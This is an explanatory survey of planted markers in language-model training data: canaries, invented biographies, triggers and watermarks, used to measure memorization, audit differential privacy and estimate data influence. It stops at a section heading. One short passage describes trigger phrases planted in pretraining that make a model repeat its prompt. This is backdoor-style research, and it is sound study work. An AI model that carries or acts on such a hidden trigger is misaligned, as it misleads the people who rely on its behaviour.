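# Planted markers in training data as instruments for studying memorization, generalization and data influence in language models

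## What planted markers are and how they are read out

A planted marker is a text or signal that researchers add to a language model's training data to measure its effect. It may be a random number, a biography of a fictional person, a phrase that triggers an odd behaviour, or a string of nonsense characters scattered through a collection of documents. Because researchers create and insert the marker, they know what text the model was trained on and how often, which they seldom know for ordinary web text. Wei (2026), in *Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data*, calls the practice "spiking". Its uses include studying how models memorize text and learn facts, and finding out whether a developer trained on a particular set of documents.

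Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, but the reproduction alone does not show why. Planted markers address this problem. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined passages memorized by Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens (words or word fragments), produced the next 32 exactly. Many of these passages, including software licences and Bible verses, occurred many times in the data. Others followed a pattern, such as a numbered sequence, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. The rest were neither frequent nor patterned in this way, and their share of the memorized text grew with model size, from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

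Ordinary prose can also be predictable enough for a model to continue it correctly without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, calibrated on passages from entries dated after training ended, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be good guessing. With endings of 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match far better evidence of memorization than a short one.

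Near-copies add a further complication. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected sequences that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that counting overlapping strings is a poor way to define what a model trained on. Cooper and colleagues argue that such results don't show verbatim output to be an unreliable sign of memorization, because a model that saw a near-copy has in effect seen the text. The fall from 40% to 1% supports them on that point.

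Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured the effect of near-copies by planting them. They inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books, trained a model on the books, and then attempted membership inference, which means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a given text was in its training data. They scored the attempts by AUC, the chance that a sequence from the training data is ranked as more likely to have been in it than a sequence from outside, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.59 for a single copy, 0.90 for ten exact copies, and 0.87 when four tokens were replaced in nine of the ten. In The Pile, the public corpus used to train Pythia, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they collected had at least one near-copy this close. Counting only exact copies there will therefore underestimate how often a text appeared in training.

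Planting a marker removes part of this doubt, because researchers can choose a text that nobody could predict, check that nothing like it already occurs in the data, and decide how many copies to add.

### What happens in training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, and the logarithm of that product is its log-likelihood. The loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, usually averaged over the tokens:

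loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)]

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of one tenth adds 2.30. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on the training text.

Pretraining trains a model from random weights on a huge general corpus. Finetuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Often this dataset consists of requests and replies, in which case only the reply tokens count towards the loss, though the model still receives the request as input. Most marker experiments use finetuning because it takes less compute. Their results may not carry over to pretraining, where a marker competes with far more text and the model is still learning the language.

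Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the resources needed for finetuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA instead, where B might be 4,096 × 8 and A 8 × 4,096. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers rather than 16.8 million. The correction can change the layer's output along at most 8 directions, and researchers can remove it afterwards or study it separately.

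Some experiments examine a model's activations as well as its output. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit the probe on examples whose answers they know and test it on new ones. For instance, they can check whether the activations for a planted falsehood are more like those for true statements or false ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

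### Four kinds of marker

A canary is a synthetic record that contains a randomly chosen secret. It is used to measure how strongly a model memorizes something it had no other way to predict. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) finetuned models to rewrite rough emails from invented senders. One reply ended with the name Noel Adler and the code 2,8,9,3. Nothing about the name makes this code more likely than the 9,999 others, so a reliable preference for it must come from training. The idea goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (2018). One of its canaries was a sequence of eight words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 267,735 and inserted into the training data five times. Memorization is often scored by exposure, which reflects how highly the model ranks the secret among all possible secrets.

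Invented facts test whether a model has learned the content of a text as well as its wording. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted short biographies of made-up people. One, Dora Sloan, was born in Phoenix, Arizona, and is a competitive diver. Since she does not exist, no other document can have supplied her birthplace. The categories overlap somewhat, because each biography also contains a random identifier, which works as a canary.

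A trigger is a phrase that causes a model to show a learned behaviour it does not otherwise show. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added pretraining examples that taught a model to repeat its prompt when a certain string appeared. The trained model repeated a significantly larger part of its prompts with the string than without it. Triggers are useful for studying how training produces a behaviour and which parts of the network are responsible for it, because researchers can switch the behaviour on and off while changing little else in the input.

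Data watermarks are used for membership inference on a whole collection of documents. In Wei's example, a publisher draws a random string, "MPadd\*t6Ex", and inserts it throughout its documents before releasing them. Later the publisher compares a model's loss on this string with its loss on other strings that the same random draw could have produced. An unusually low loss is evidence that the model trained on the collection. A watermark can also be random noise, which Bordt and Pawelczyk added to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. This variant requires control over the training.

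### From insertion to comparison

For all four kinds, researchers choose the marker, insert it a known number of times (the dose), train the model, read out the effect and compare it with a control.

Researchers choose markers at random where possible, because they then know which other markers they could have drawn. Natural text has no such list of alternatives, so it needs other precautions. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) used 100 sequences from web pages newer than The Pile, after checking that none shared 50 or more characters in a row with it. It also used a shuffled version of each sequence, with the same tokens in random order, to separate the effect of familiar vocabulary from that of predictable structure. Invented facts need a different check, because a model may guess the right answer. For *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan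 and colleagues put their questions about fictional events to a strong model that had not seen the documents. In their multiple-choice tests, they used only the questions it could not answer.

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each marker a dose of 0 to 256 copies so that easy and hard texts would be spread evenly across doses. When the length of training is fixed, a higher dose also reduces the amount of other data the model sees. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, replaced ordinary examples with canaries, so their high-dose models saw fewer ordinary examples.

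Researchers can use two kinds of control. A marker that they prepared but never inserted shows how the model treats texts of that type in general. A second model, trained in the same way but without any markers, shows how easy the inserted text is for a model that has not trained on it. For one of their models, Bordt and Pawelczyk had the original OLMo-2-1B as this second model and could compare the two on every marker. Few groups can afford a second pretraining run, so unused markers are the more common control.

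With enough unused markers the comparison becomes a statistical test. Cooper and colleagues score a candidate text and N controls in the same way, with higher scores for texts that the model produces more readily, and compute

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

With 99 controls, a candidate that beats them all has p = 0.01, meaning that an unseen text of the same type would do this well at most once in a hundred draws. This holds only if the controls are also unseen, which can be hard to ensure with natural text. Cooper and colleagues used the novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which is newer than the model under test, as a control for *The Hunger Games*. The newer novel repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", so they had to remove the familiar passages first.

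### Three readouts

Wei and colleagues measure the effect of their markers in three ways. The first is the loss on the marker itself. The second is a choice among candidates, such as ten possible usernames, where the candidate with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer. The third is free generation, where the model continues a prompt and the researchers compare the continuation with the original. Generation often uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

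These readouts can disagree about the same marker. Noel Adler's code, written here without commas, can again serve as an example, with made-up probabilities. A model that predicts four digits but has learned nothing about the code gives each digit a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 per digit. Suppose that after training it gives 7 a probability of 0.30 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.25, with the rest spread evenly. After a 7, all digits are equally likely at each remaining position. After a 2, each of the remaining correct digits, 8, 9 and 3, has a probability of 0.5 given the correct digits before it. The true code now has a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.1%, and the loss has dropped to 0.87 per digit. The code also ranks first among all 10,000, because each code that begins with 7 has a probability of only 0.03%. But greedy decoding does not produce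 the code, because it picks 7 as the first digit.

Loss can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the model did not expect digits at first and gave each one a probability of 0.02, its loss on the code would be 3.91. Training that taught it only the format would lower the loss to 2.30, even though the model had learned nothing about Noel Adler. The loss on an unused code would fall by the same amount, so a drop in loss means little without such a control. Having the model choose among candidate codes avoids the problem, because all the candidates share the format.

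Real models show the same gap between loss and generation. Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in loss for Wikipedia passages at 4 copies in an 8-billion-parameter model, while verbatim recall began to show one only at 16. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lag over time in natural text. Within the first 1% of training, a Pythia model's loss on passages it would eventually memorize had separated from its loss on comparison passages, well before it could reproduce most of the passages it would memorize exactly. Exact matching is also fragile. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

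Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorized text from text that can be extracted in practice. Using a newer book by the same author as a comparison, they judged that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages were so improbable that producing one would take longer than the age of the universe.

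Generation can also overstate memorization if the prompt contains the answer. A capable model told to repeat a text does so equally well whether or not the text was in its training data. A prompt used to test memorization must therefore leave out the secret.

### Memorization, knowledge and influence

Even a sound readout measures only one kind of effect. Verbatim memorization means the model can reproduce the marker's exact tokens, which researchers test by prompting it with the beginning of the marker and checking whether it produces the rest. Knowledge of a fact means the model can use the content in a new setting, such as answering a question whose wording never appeared in training. Influence on behaviour is broader and means the model acts differently than it would have without the marker, whether or not it can recite or explain anything.

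How well a model memorizes text can differ from how well it learns the facts in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the same fictional events in news articles, blog posts and other styles, as well as in bare lists of facts. Question-answering accuracy improved least after training on the lists, although these stated the facts most directly and, being shorter, were repeated more often. When fictional text made up half or all of the training data instead of 5%, the models seemed to memorize it verbatim without any visible period of generalization. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that some of the gains in accuracy may reflect general familiarity with the fictional material more than knowledge of particular events. In a related result, Wei and colleagues found that, at high doses, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied paraphrases of their biographies was better at supplying personal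 details from a name alone than one trained on exact copies.

Planted text can influence a model without giving it useful knowledge. Wei and colleagues also planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in multiple-choice form with the correct answers. When they tested the model on the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, its accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose.

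## Canaries: random secrets as a measure of memorization

Researchers first planted canaries to find out whether language models memorize details irrelevant to their task. In *The Secret Sharer*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a model on the combined text. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole text. When given the sentence up to the first three digits, it completed the number correctly under greedy decoding. It did so again in repeated experiments that supplied two to four digits.

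Carlini and colleagues found memorization even though they stopped training before the point of overtraining, when a model starts to get worse on new text. When they deliberately overtrained a model on 5% of the data, memorization rose until the tenth pass, where the model did best on held-out text, and then stopped rising. Dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overtraining, did not prevent memorization. It also occurred in a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences. That model made a planted number 1,000 times more likely than chance after one insertion and memorized it completely after four.

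### Exposure

Exposure avoids the pitfalls of raw loss by ranking the secret among all the others that the researchers could have drawn. Carlini and colleagues sort these candidates by the probability the model gives them and note the position, or rank, of the true one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, and log₂(10,000) is 13.29. A code that ranks first has the maximum exposure, 13.29 bits. At rank 100 the exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits, and at rank 10,000 it is zero. Exposure rises by one bit each time the rank halves.

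If the model never trained on the code, every rank is equally likely. The median exposure is then 1 bit, and the mean is about 1.44 bits (1/ln 2) because a few codes rank near the top by luck. The chance of scoring at least k bits is about 1 in 2ᵏ, so on average eight of 64 unused codes would reach 3 bits and one would reach 6. A few bits of exposure on a single canary are therefore weak evidence of memorization, and a median over many canaries is much safer.

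The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so exposures for different formats are not comparable. The eight-word canary described earlier has a maximum of 144 bits, which corresponds to about 2^144 candidates. No one can score that many, so researchers estimate the rank. They can score a random sample, but a sample of 1,000 cannot distinguish rank 1 in a billion from rank 1 in a million. Carlini and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to the scores of sampled candidates and extrapolated to the canary. Their estimates can exceed the true maximum, which helps separate a canary that narrowly ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin.

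### Why a top-ranked secret may not appear

As in the example of Noel Adler's code, a secret can rank first even though greedy decoding fails to produce it. In one experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, the canary "The random number is 281265017" ranked first among a billion candidates. The model gave the sentence a probability of about 1 in 25,000, roughly 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed in one digit. Yet the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong.

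A model may fail to produce many canaries even when nearly all of them rank first. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI planted codes such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP in the training data of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. After 16 copies, 199 of 216 measured codes ranked first, but greedy decoding produced only 73 of them. After 32 copies, all of them ranked first and the model produced nearly all. Each code was ranked against only 19,999 sampled codes out of about 8.8 trillion possible, so ranking first also meant less than it would have for a four-digit code.

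An attacker who can read the model's probabilities can search for a secret instead of relying on greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that keeps a list of partial secrets and always extends the most probable one. It found a memorized nine-digit number after about 100,000 evaluations, compared with the billion needed to try every candidate. In their tests with numbers of this length, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. High exposure is therefore a good predictor of what a determined attacker can recover, but not of what an ordinary user will come across.

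Their largest test used the model behind Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The model was trained on billions of word sequences written by millions of users. It did not measurably memorize canaries that occurred only once in a billion sequences. Even 10,000 copies raised the exposure only to 10 bits, meaning the canary was about 1,000 times more likely than a random phrase of the same form, but still too unlikely for the search to find.

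### Copying and recall

A model can train on a canary many times without memorizing it if the task doesn't require memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues demonstrated this by varying what the training input reveals about the canary. In their email task, the canary is a code that always appears in the reply, while the input shows the code, replaces it with the word "redacted", or gives it in an encoded form.

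Noel Adler's code, 2,8,9,3, illustrates the two encodings. In binary, it becomes 00101101001101. The other encoding adds each digit after the first to the original digit before it and keeps only the last digit of the sum, which turns 2893 into 2072. A fixed list then converts these digits into fruits, so the input reads "cherry apple kiwi cherry". Either encoding determines the code completely, but the model has to infer the conversion.

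After training, the researchers tested the models with the code removed from the input, with the original code, and with a different code. Only the test without the code measures memory. The test with a different code shows whether a correct answer in the test with the original code came from reading the input. The researchers ran these tests on the emails and on three tasks where finetuning also made the models more useful: classifying bank customers' queries, answering questions about financial tables, and finding buttons and fields in screenshots. The table gives median exposures with the code removed. The maximum possible exposure is 13.29 bits for the text tasks and 14.29 for the screenshots.

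| Task and model | Code visible in training | Code redacted in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bank queries, GPT-OSS-20B | below 1.2 after 64 copies | 13.29 after 16 copies |
| Financial tables, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 copies | 13.29 after 32 copies |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 copies | 14.29 after 4 copies |

After hundreds of repetitions with the code visible in the input, the models were still no better than chance at recalling it. But when the input contained a different code, the bank-query model copied the new one every time, and the screenshot model did so in 91.2% of cases.

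The loss function may explain why. For each token, training raises the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model can copy and gives each visible digit a probability of 0.999, 1 − p is only 0.001, so it has almost nothing left to learn beyond copying. If the code is redacted, the model starts with a probability of about 0.1 per digit, and 1 − p is 0.9. It can then reduce the loss only by learning to recall the code from what remains in the input, such as the name Noel Adler. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a randomly initialized model, which has not yet learned to copy, might memorize visible codes as well.

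Encoded inputs mostly gave results in between. In the screenshot task, the researchers also scrambled the displayed code by shifting its characters along the alphabet and reversing their order. After four copies, a shift of four places alone gave a median exposure of 3.05, and combining it with reversal in blocks of eight gave 8.76, compared with 14.29 for redaction. The model tended to memorize more when the code was harder to derive from the input.

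For the most part, the models had not learned to decode. After 64 copies, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B produced all 64 training codes when given the encoded versions, but none of 256 new codes in binary and only four or five in fruit. They could usually copy the same new codes when the input gave them as plain digits. The models seem to have learned which code belongs to which familiar string, along with fragments of the rule, since they got the first digit of most new codes right. A correct answer to an encoded input can thus be memorization, even if the model fails without the encoded string.

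### Dose, placement and other canaries

With the code redacted, memorization rises with the number of copies, often abruptly. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B had a median exposure of 2.46 bits after 16 copies in the financial task and reached the maximum of 13.29 after 32. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model on the easier email task, had a median of 4 bits after eight copies and reached the maximum by 16. A number of copies that causes little memorization in one experiment may therefore be more than enough to cause it in another.

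Exposure also depends on where the copies appear in training. There was a hint of this in *The Secret Sharer*, where exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then tended to fall until the next copy. For Qwen3-1.7B, moving eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In the bank-query task, the medians for early, middle and late placement were 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stayed constant. When the learning rate declined towards zero, as it does in many real training runs, the order reversed, with medians of 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. The model has less time to forget late copies, but it hardly learns from them if its updates have become tiny. The two schedules also differed in their peak learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decline.

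Canaries seem to interfere with one another, which is especially awkward for anyone who runs such tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on emails containing canaries at six doses, from 2 to 64 copies. Canaries with two copies had exposure well above that of unused codes, which the model had never trained on, and the model could reproduce many of the canaries with four. When the researchers then gave every canary two copies, exposure fell to the level of the unused codes. Whether two copies are enough for memorization seemed to depend on which other canaries were in the data.

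The mixed run also contained many more canary examples in total, so this comparison changed two things. Two further experiments narrow down the explanation. In the screenshot task, the researchers kept a group of canaries with few copies unchanged, including their positions in the data, and replaced some ordinary examples with other canaries that had 8 or 16 copies. Median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries with one copy, and from 9.97 to the maximum for those with two. For Qwen3-4B, they also kept the total number of canary examples constant. They trained on 64 canaries with eight copies each, plus a second group of the same size, and changed only whether the second group's last copies came shortly before or shortly after the first group's. Placing them before rather than after raised the exposure of 86% of the first group, with a median gain of 4.77 bits.

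Familiarity with the format alone does not seem to explain why the additional canaries raise the first group's exposure. When the researchers replaced the second group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each, the median exposure of the first group was 1.16, compared with 7.21 with the repeated canaries and 1.91 with no second group. However, this was a single training run, and the mechanism remains unclear. These are also all finetuning experiments, so we can't tell from them how strongly canaries interfere in pretraining.

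Researchers often put low-dose and high-dose canaries in the same training run so that they can measure the whole dose curve at once. This makes the results harder to use in an audit, because a threshold of two copies measured in such a run may not apply to a private record in training data without high-dose canaries.

### A lower bound on privacy loss

Canaries can also test a formal promise. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

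Pr(outcome in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome in S, without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. A smaller ε is a stronger promise. At ε = 1, adding the record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times more likely, and at ε = 4 about 55 times. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, typically around 1 in 100,000. The standard method, DP-SGD, keeps the promise by capping each example's contribution to a weight update and then adding random noise.

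A proof gives an upper bound on a training method's ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the audit's lower bound is higher than the proven upper bound, the proof or the software contains a mistake.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) sets out the derivation. An auditor trains some models with a canary and some without, and applies a fixed test to each, for example whether the loss on the canary is below a threshold. Let S be the outcomes in which the test reports the canary as present. With the canary in the data, the probability of S is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). Without it, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

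TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking the natural logarithm yields

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the test detects the canary in 20% of the models trained with it and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. With a negligible δ, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.20/0.02) = ln 10, or about 2.3. A method with a proven ε of 1 could not have produced these rates, because it allows a ratio of at most about 2.7. The test's negative results give a second lower bound in the same way, ln(0.98/0.80), or about 0.2. The auditor may use the larger bound.

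The auditor only has estimates of the two rates, and chance could have inflated their ratio. A cautious auditor therefore uses the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. If the figures of 20% and 2% come from 1,000 models of each kind, these limits are about 17.6% and 3.1%, and the bound drops from 2.3 to about 1.7 at 95% confidence. With 100 models of each kind, the limits are 12.7% and 7.0%, and the bound is only about 0.6. The auditor therefore needs hundreds of training runs to keep sampling error from removing most of the bound.

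### Auditing with one run

In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) used many canaries in one training run instead of training many models. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones left out, and makes no guess about the rest.

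The share of correct guesses limits ε. Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If δ is zero, differential privacy allows the trained model to be at most e^ε times more probable in one case than in the other, so by Bayes' rule the odds can shift to at most e^ε to 1. Each guess is then correct with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

An auditor guessing which canaries were in the training data can expect to be right at most 75% of the time for an ε of 1.1, and 98.2% for an ε of 4. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right has odds of 9 to 1, which suggests an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2. Allowing for luck at 95% confidence gives a lower bound of about 1.6. Steinke and colleagues prove that this calculation remains valid even when all the canaries are tested on one model, with an additional correction for δ.

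They tested the method on an image classifier, with 5,000 canaries and access to every intermediate state of the model. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At the weakest setting, the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The bounds are lower than those from many-run audits, and better guessing would close only part of the gap. In an idealized example with a true ε of 4.38, the best bound the method could give was 2.675. The analysis has to cover contrived algorithms that occasionally reveal many canaries at once, which magnifies the effect of δ far beyond what seems realistic.

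The bound holds even when canaries interfere with each other, because its proof does not assume otherwise. But interference can make canaries harder to detect. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes a way to select canaries that are easy to detect and interfere little with each other. This selection method improved single-run audits, but they still gave weaker bounds than audits with many runs.

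### Which canaries leak most

An audit can detect only the leakage that its canaries reveal. In *The Secret Sharer*, a nine-digit canary had an exposure of 31 bits when the model was trained without differential privacy. Training with a strong guarantee (ε = 0.65) reduced the exposure to 1.1 bits, but training with an ε of one billion, which guarantees effectively nothing, still reduced it to 2.8 bits. Either a little noise protects far better than the theory can prove, or this canary was not a sensitive enough test.

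Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, looked for more sensitive canaries. Each canary was ordinary text followed by a secret, usually a single token. The simplest design drew the token at random. Others used the rarest tokens in the data, pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, or the model's least likely continuation. The most extreme design used newly added vocabulary tokens that the model had never trained on. The table gives the percentage of canaries inserted into dialogue data that a simple loss threshold detected when set to falsely flag 1% of unused canaries.

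| Model | Random token | Rare token | Rare pair | Least likely to the model | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 49.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula above would give an ε of about 1.4 for the random-token result and 3.9 for the new-token result, ignoring δ and sampling error. Only the choice of secret differed between the two. New tokens work well because training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when that token occurs, so other text does not overwrite the effect of a canary that has its own token. Rare tokens have the same advantage to a lesser degree.

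Rare tokens and rare pairs beat random ones in all four models, but new tokens did worse than random ones in Llama-3.2-1B. Raising the learning rate for that model from 0.00002 to 0.00005 almost doubled the detection rate for new tokens, to 54.6%, but somewhat reduced the model's general performance. All these figures come from runs where the loss covered only the secret. When it also covered the preceding text, as it would in pretraining, detection of new tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 49.6% to 13.2%, and detection of random ones fell from 4.2% to 0.8%.

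Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2 small after training it with a proven ε of 4. They used the single-run method with 1,000 canaries, inserting half of them and making 100 guesses. They relied only on the probabilities the finished model gives to text, much as an outside user might. Averaged over four settings, new-token canaries gave a lower bound of 0.97 at 95% confidence, while random ones gave 0.09. In one of those settings, rare pairs did best, with 1.29. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score would have given a bound of only 2.99 at the stricter 99% confidence level, so this audit could not have confirmed an ε of 4.

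The lower bound of about 1 also required favourable conditions. The model trained on each inserted canary about 100 times, and the bound was zero when it trained on each about once or when the loss covered the whole text. The researchers put random tokens in front of the secret in these audits because, in the setting where they compared the two, random tokens gave a bound of 0.84 and ordinary text gave 0.63. The true ε of the training method lies between the audit's lower bound of about 1 and the proof's upper bound of 4. The audit alone is not enough to determine how much of that gap comes from a cautious proof and how much from a weak test.

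Stranger canaries are not always better, as the Llama result suggests. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, point out that LoRA's small correction may be unable to learn text too unlike the model's earlier training data. They have the model generate its own canaries at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. When they finetuned the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on emails with LoRA, these canaries, which look like odd emails rather than noise, gave stronger signals than earlier designs. The degree of randomness that produced the most memorization increased with the size of the LoRA correction. It was lower for tests that required the model to complete the text than for tests of whether the text had been in the training data. The canaries can also show whether secrets leak through text that the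 finetuned model generates.

### What a low reading says about real records

A high reading on canaries shows that a training method can leak, but a low one supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a model reproduces none of 64 canaries. If the canaries behave like independent draws from some population of records, then with 95% confidence the model would reproduce fewer than about 4.6% of that population. For a company with a million customer records, that could still be tens of thousands. The bound also applies only to records that resemble the canaries in content, number of copies and position in training, which real records seldom do.

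Low exposure after training on visible codes is a fair estimate for a customer number that always appears in the request before the reply, but it is little evidence about a number that the model has to supply from the customer's name. In pretraining, every token counts towards the loss, including the first occurrence of a repeated number, which the model cannot copy from earlier in the document. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, to report when the copies appeared and how the learning rate changed, and to give exposure alongside exact recovery. They note that their results concern random codes and that facts about a person may behave differently.

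The exposure of real secrets can vary widely within a single collection. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose correspondence became public during an investigation. The emails contained ten credit card and social security numbers that the employees had sent themselves. Exposure ranged from 10 to 32 bits among the six social security numbers, and the search recovered only the one with the highest exposure. It also recovered two of the four credit card numbers. All ten numbers had far higher exposure than an unseen number would, but a canary with exposure as low as the lowest of them would not have shown that three were recoverable.

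Panda and colleagues similarly criticize model developers for reporting low memorization based on random canaries while other researchers were extracting real training text from large models. Extraction recovers whatever text leaks most easily, and a random canary is rarely the easiest text to memorize. New-token canaries come closer to the worst case, but no customer's data contains tokens that exist nowhere else. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that canaries resembling real data may do more to reassure users that records like theirs are safe.

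## Randomized insertion in full pretraining runs

Some book passages are much easier to predict than others, a problem that random codes avoid. When a model predicts an inserted passage well, it may be because the model trained on the passage or because the passage is easy to predict. Researchers can separate the two explanations by choosing at random which passages to insert into the training data.

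### Why random assignment works

Wei writes the comparison as a regression:

Y = α + βD + ε

Here Y is the outcome for one passage, such as the model's loss on it, and D is 1 if the researchers inserted the passage and 0 if they withheld it. Everything else that affects the outcome, including how predictable the passage is, goes into ε. Fitting the equation gives α, the average outcome for withheld passages, and β, the average outcome for inserted passages minus α. This difference measures the effect of insertion only if ε is unrelated to D. Deciding each insertion by coin flip ensures that, apart from chance imbalances, because the result of the flip doesn't depend on the passage's characteristics.

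Suppose inserting a passage lowers a model's loss on it by exactly 0.5. The table gives made-up losses for six passages and one random draw of three to insert.

| Passage | Loss if withheld | Loss if inserted | Result of the draw | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | inserted | 1.5 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.9 | withheld | 2.4 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.3 | withheld | 2.8 |
| D | 3.2 | 2.7 | inserted | 2.7 |
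| E | 3.6 | 3.1 | inserted | 3.1 |
| F | 4.0 | 3.5 | withheld | 4.0 |

The researchers see only the last two columns. The inserted passages have an average loss of 2.43 and the withheld ones 3.07, so the estimate of β is −0.63. If the researchers had inserted the three most predictable passages, the averages would have been 1.9 and 3.6, and the estimate −1.7, more than three times the true effect. There are 20 ways to draw three passages from six, and the estimates from all 20 average exactly −0.5, the true effect. The estimate from a single draw is typically off by about 0.6, but with 600 passages of the same kind the typical error falls below 0.06.

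The calculation also assumes that inserting one passage does not affect the outcome for another, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Suppose the inserted passages make the model more familiar with old-fashioned prose, which lowers its loss on the withheld passages by 0.2 but does not further lower its loss on the inserted ones. The expected estimate then shrinks to −0.3, even though the loss on each inserted passage is still 0.5 lower than in a model trained on none of them. Comparison with a second model trained without any insertions would reveal the 0.2 drop on the withheld passages.

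Training data sometimes already contains useful randomness. The Pile's creators held out a random sample of documents and repeated some of the sources in the training portion, with Wikipedia appearing up to three times. Wei compared Pythia's predictions on up to 1,000 training and held-out documents from each source and found little difference, even for Wikipedia, so a few repetitions seem to have had little effect on this measure. The same data cannot show how Pythia would have turned out with no Wikipedia at all, because The Pile's creators chose its sources deliberately. Wei argues for spiking because it lets developers add the randomness needed to answer such questions.

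### The Hubble models

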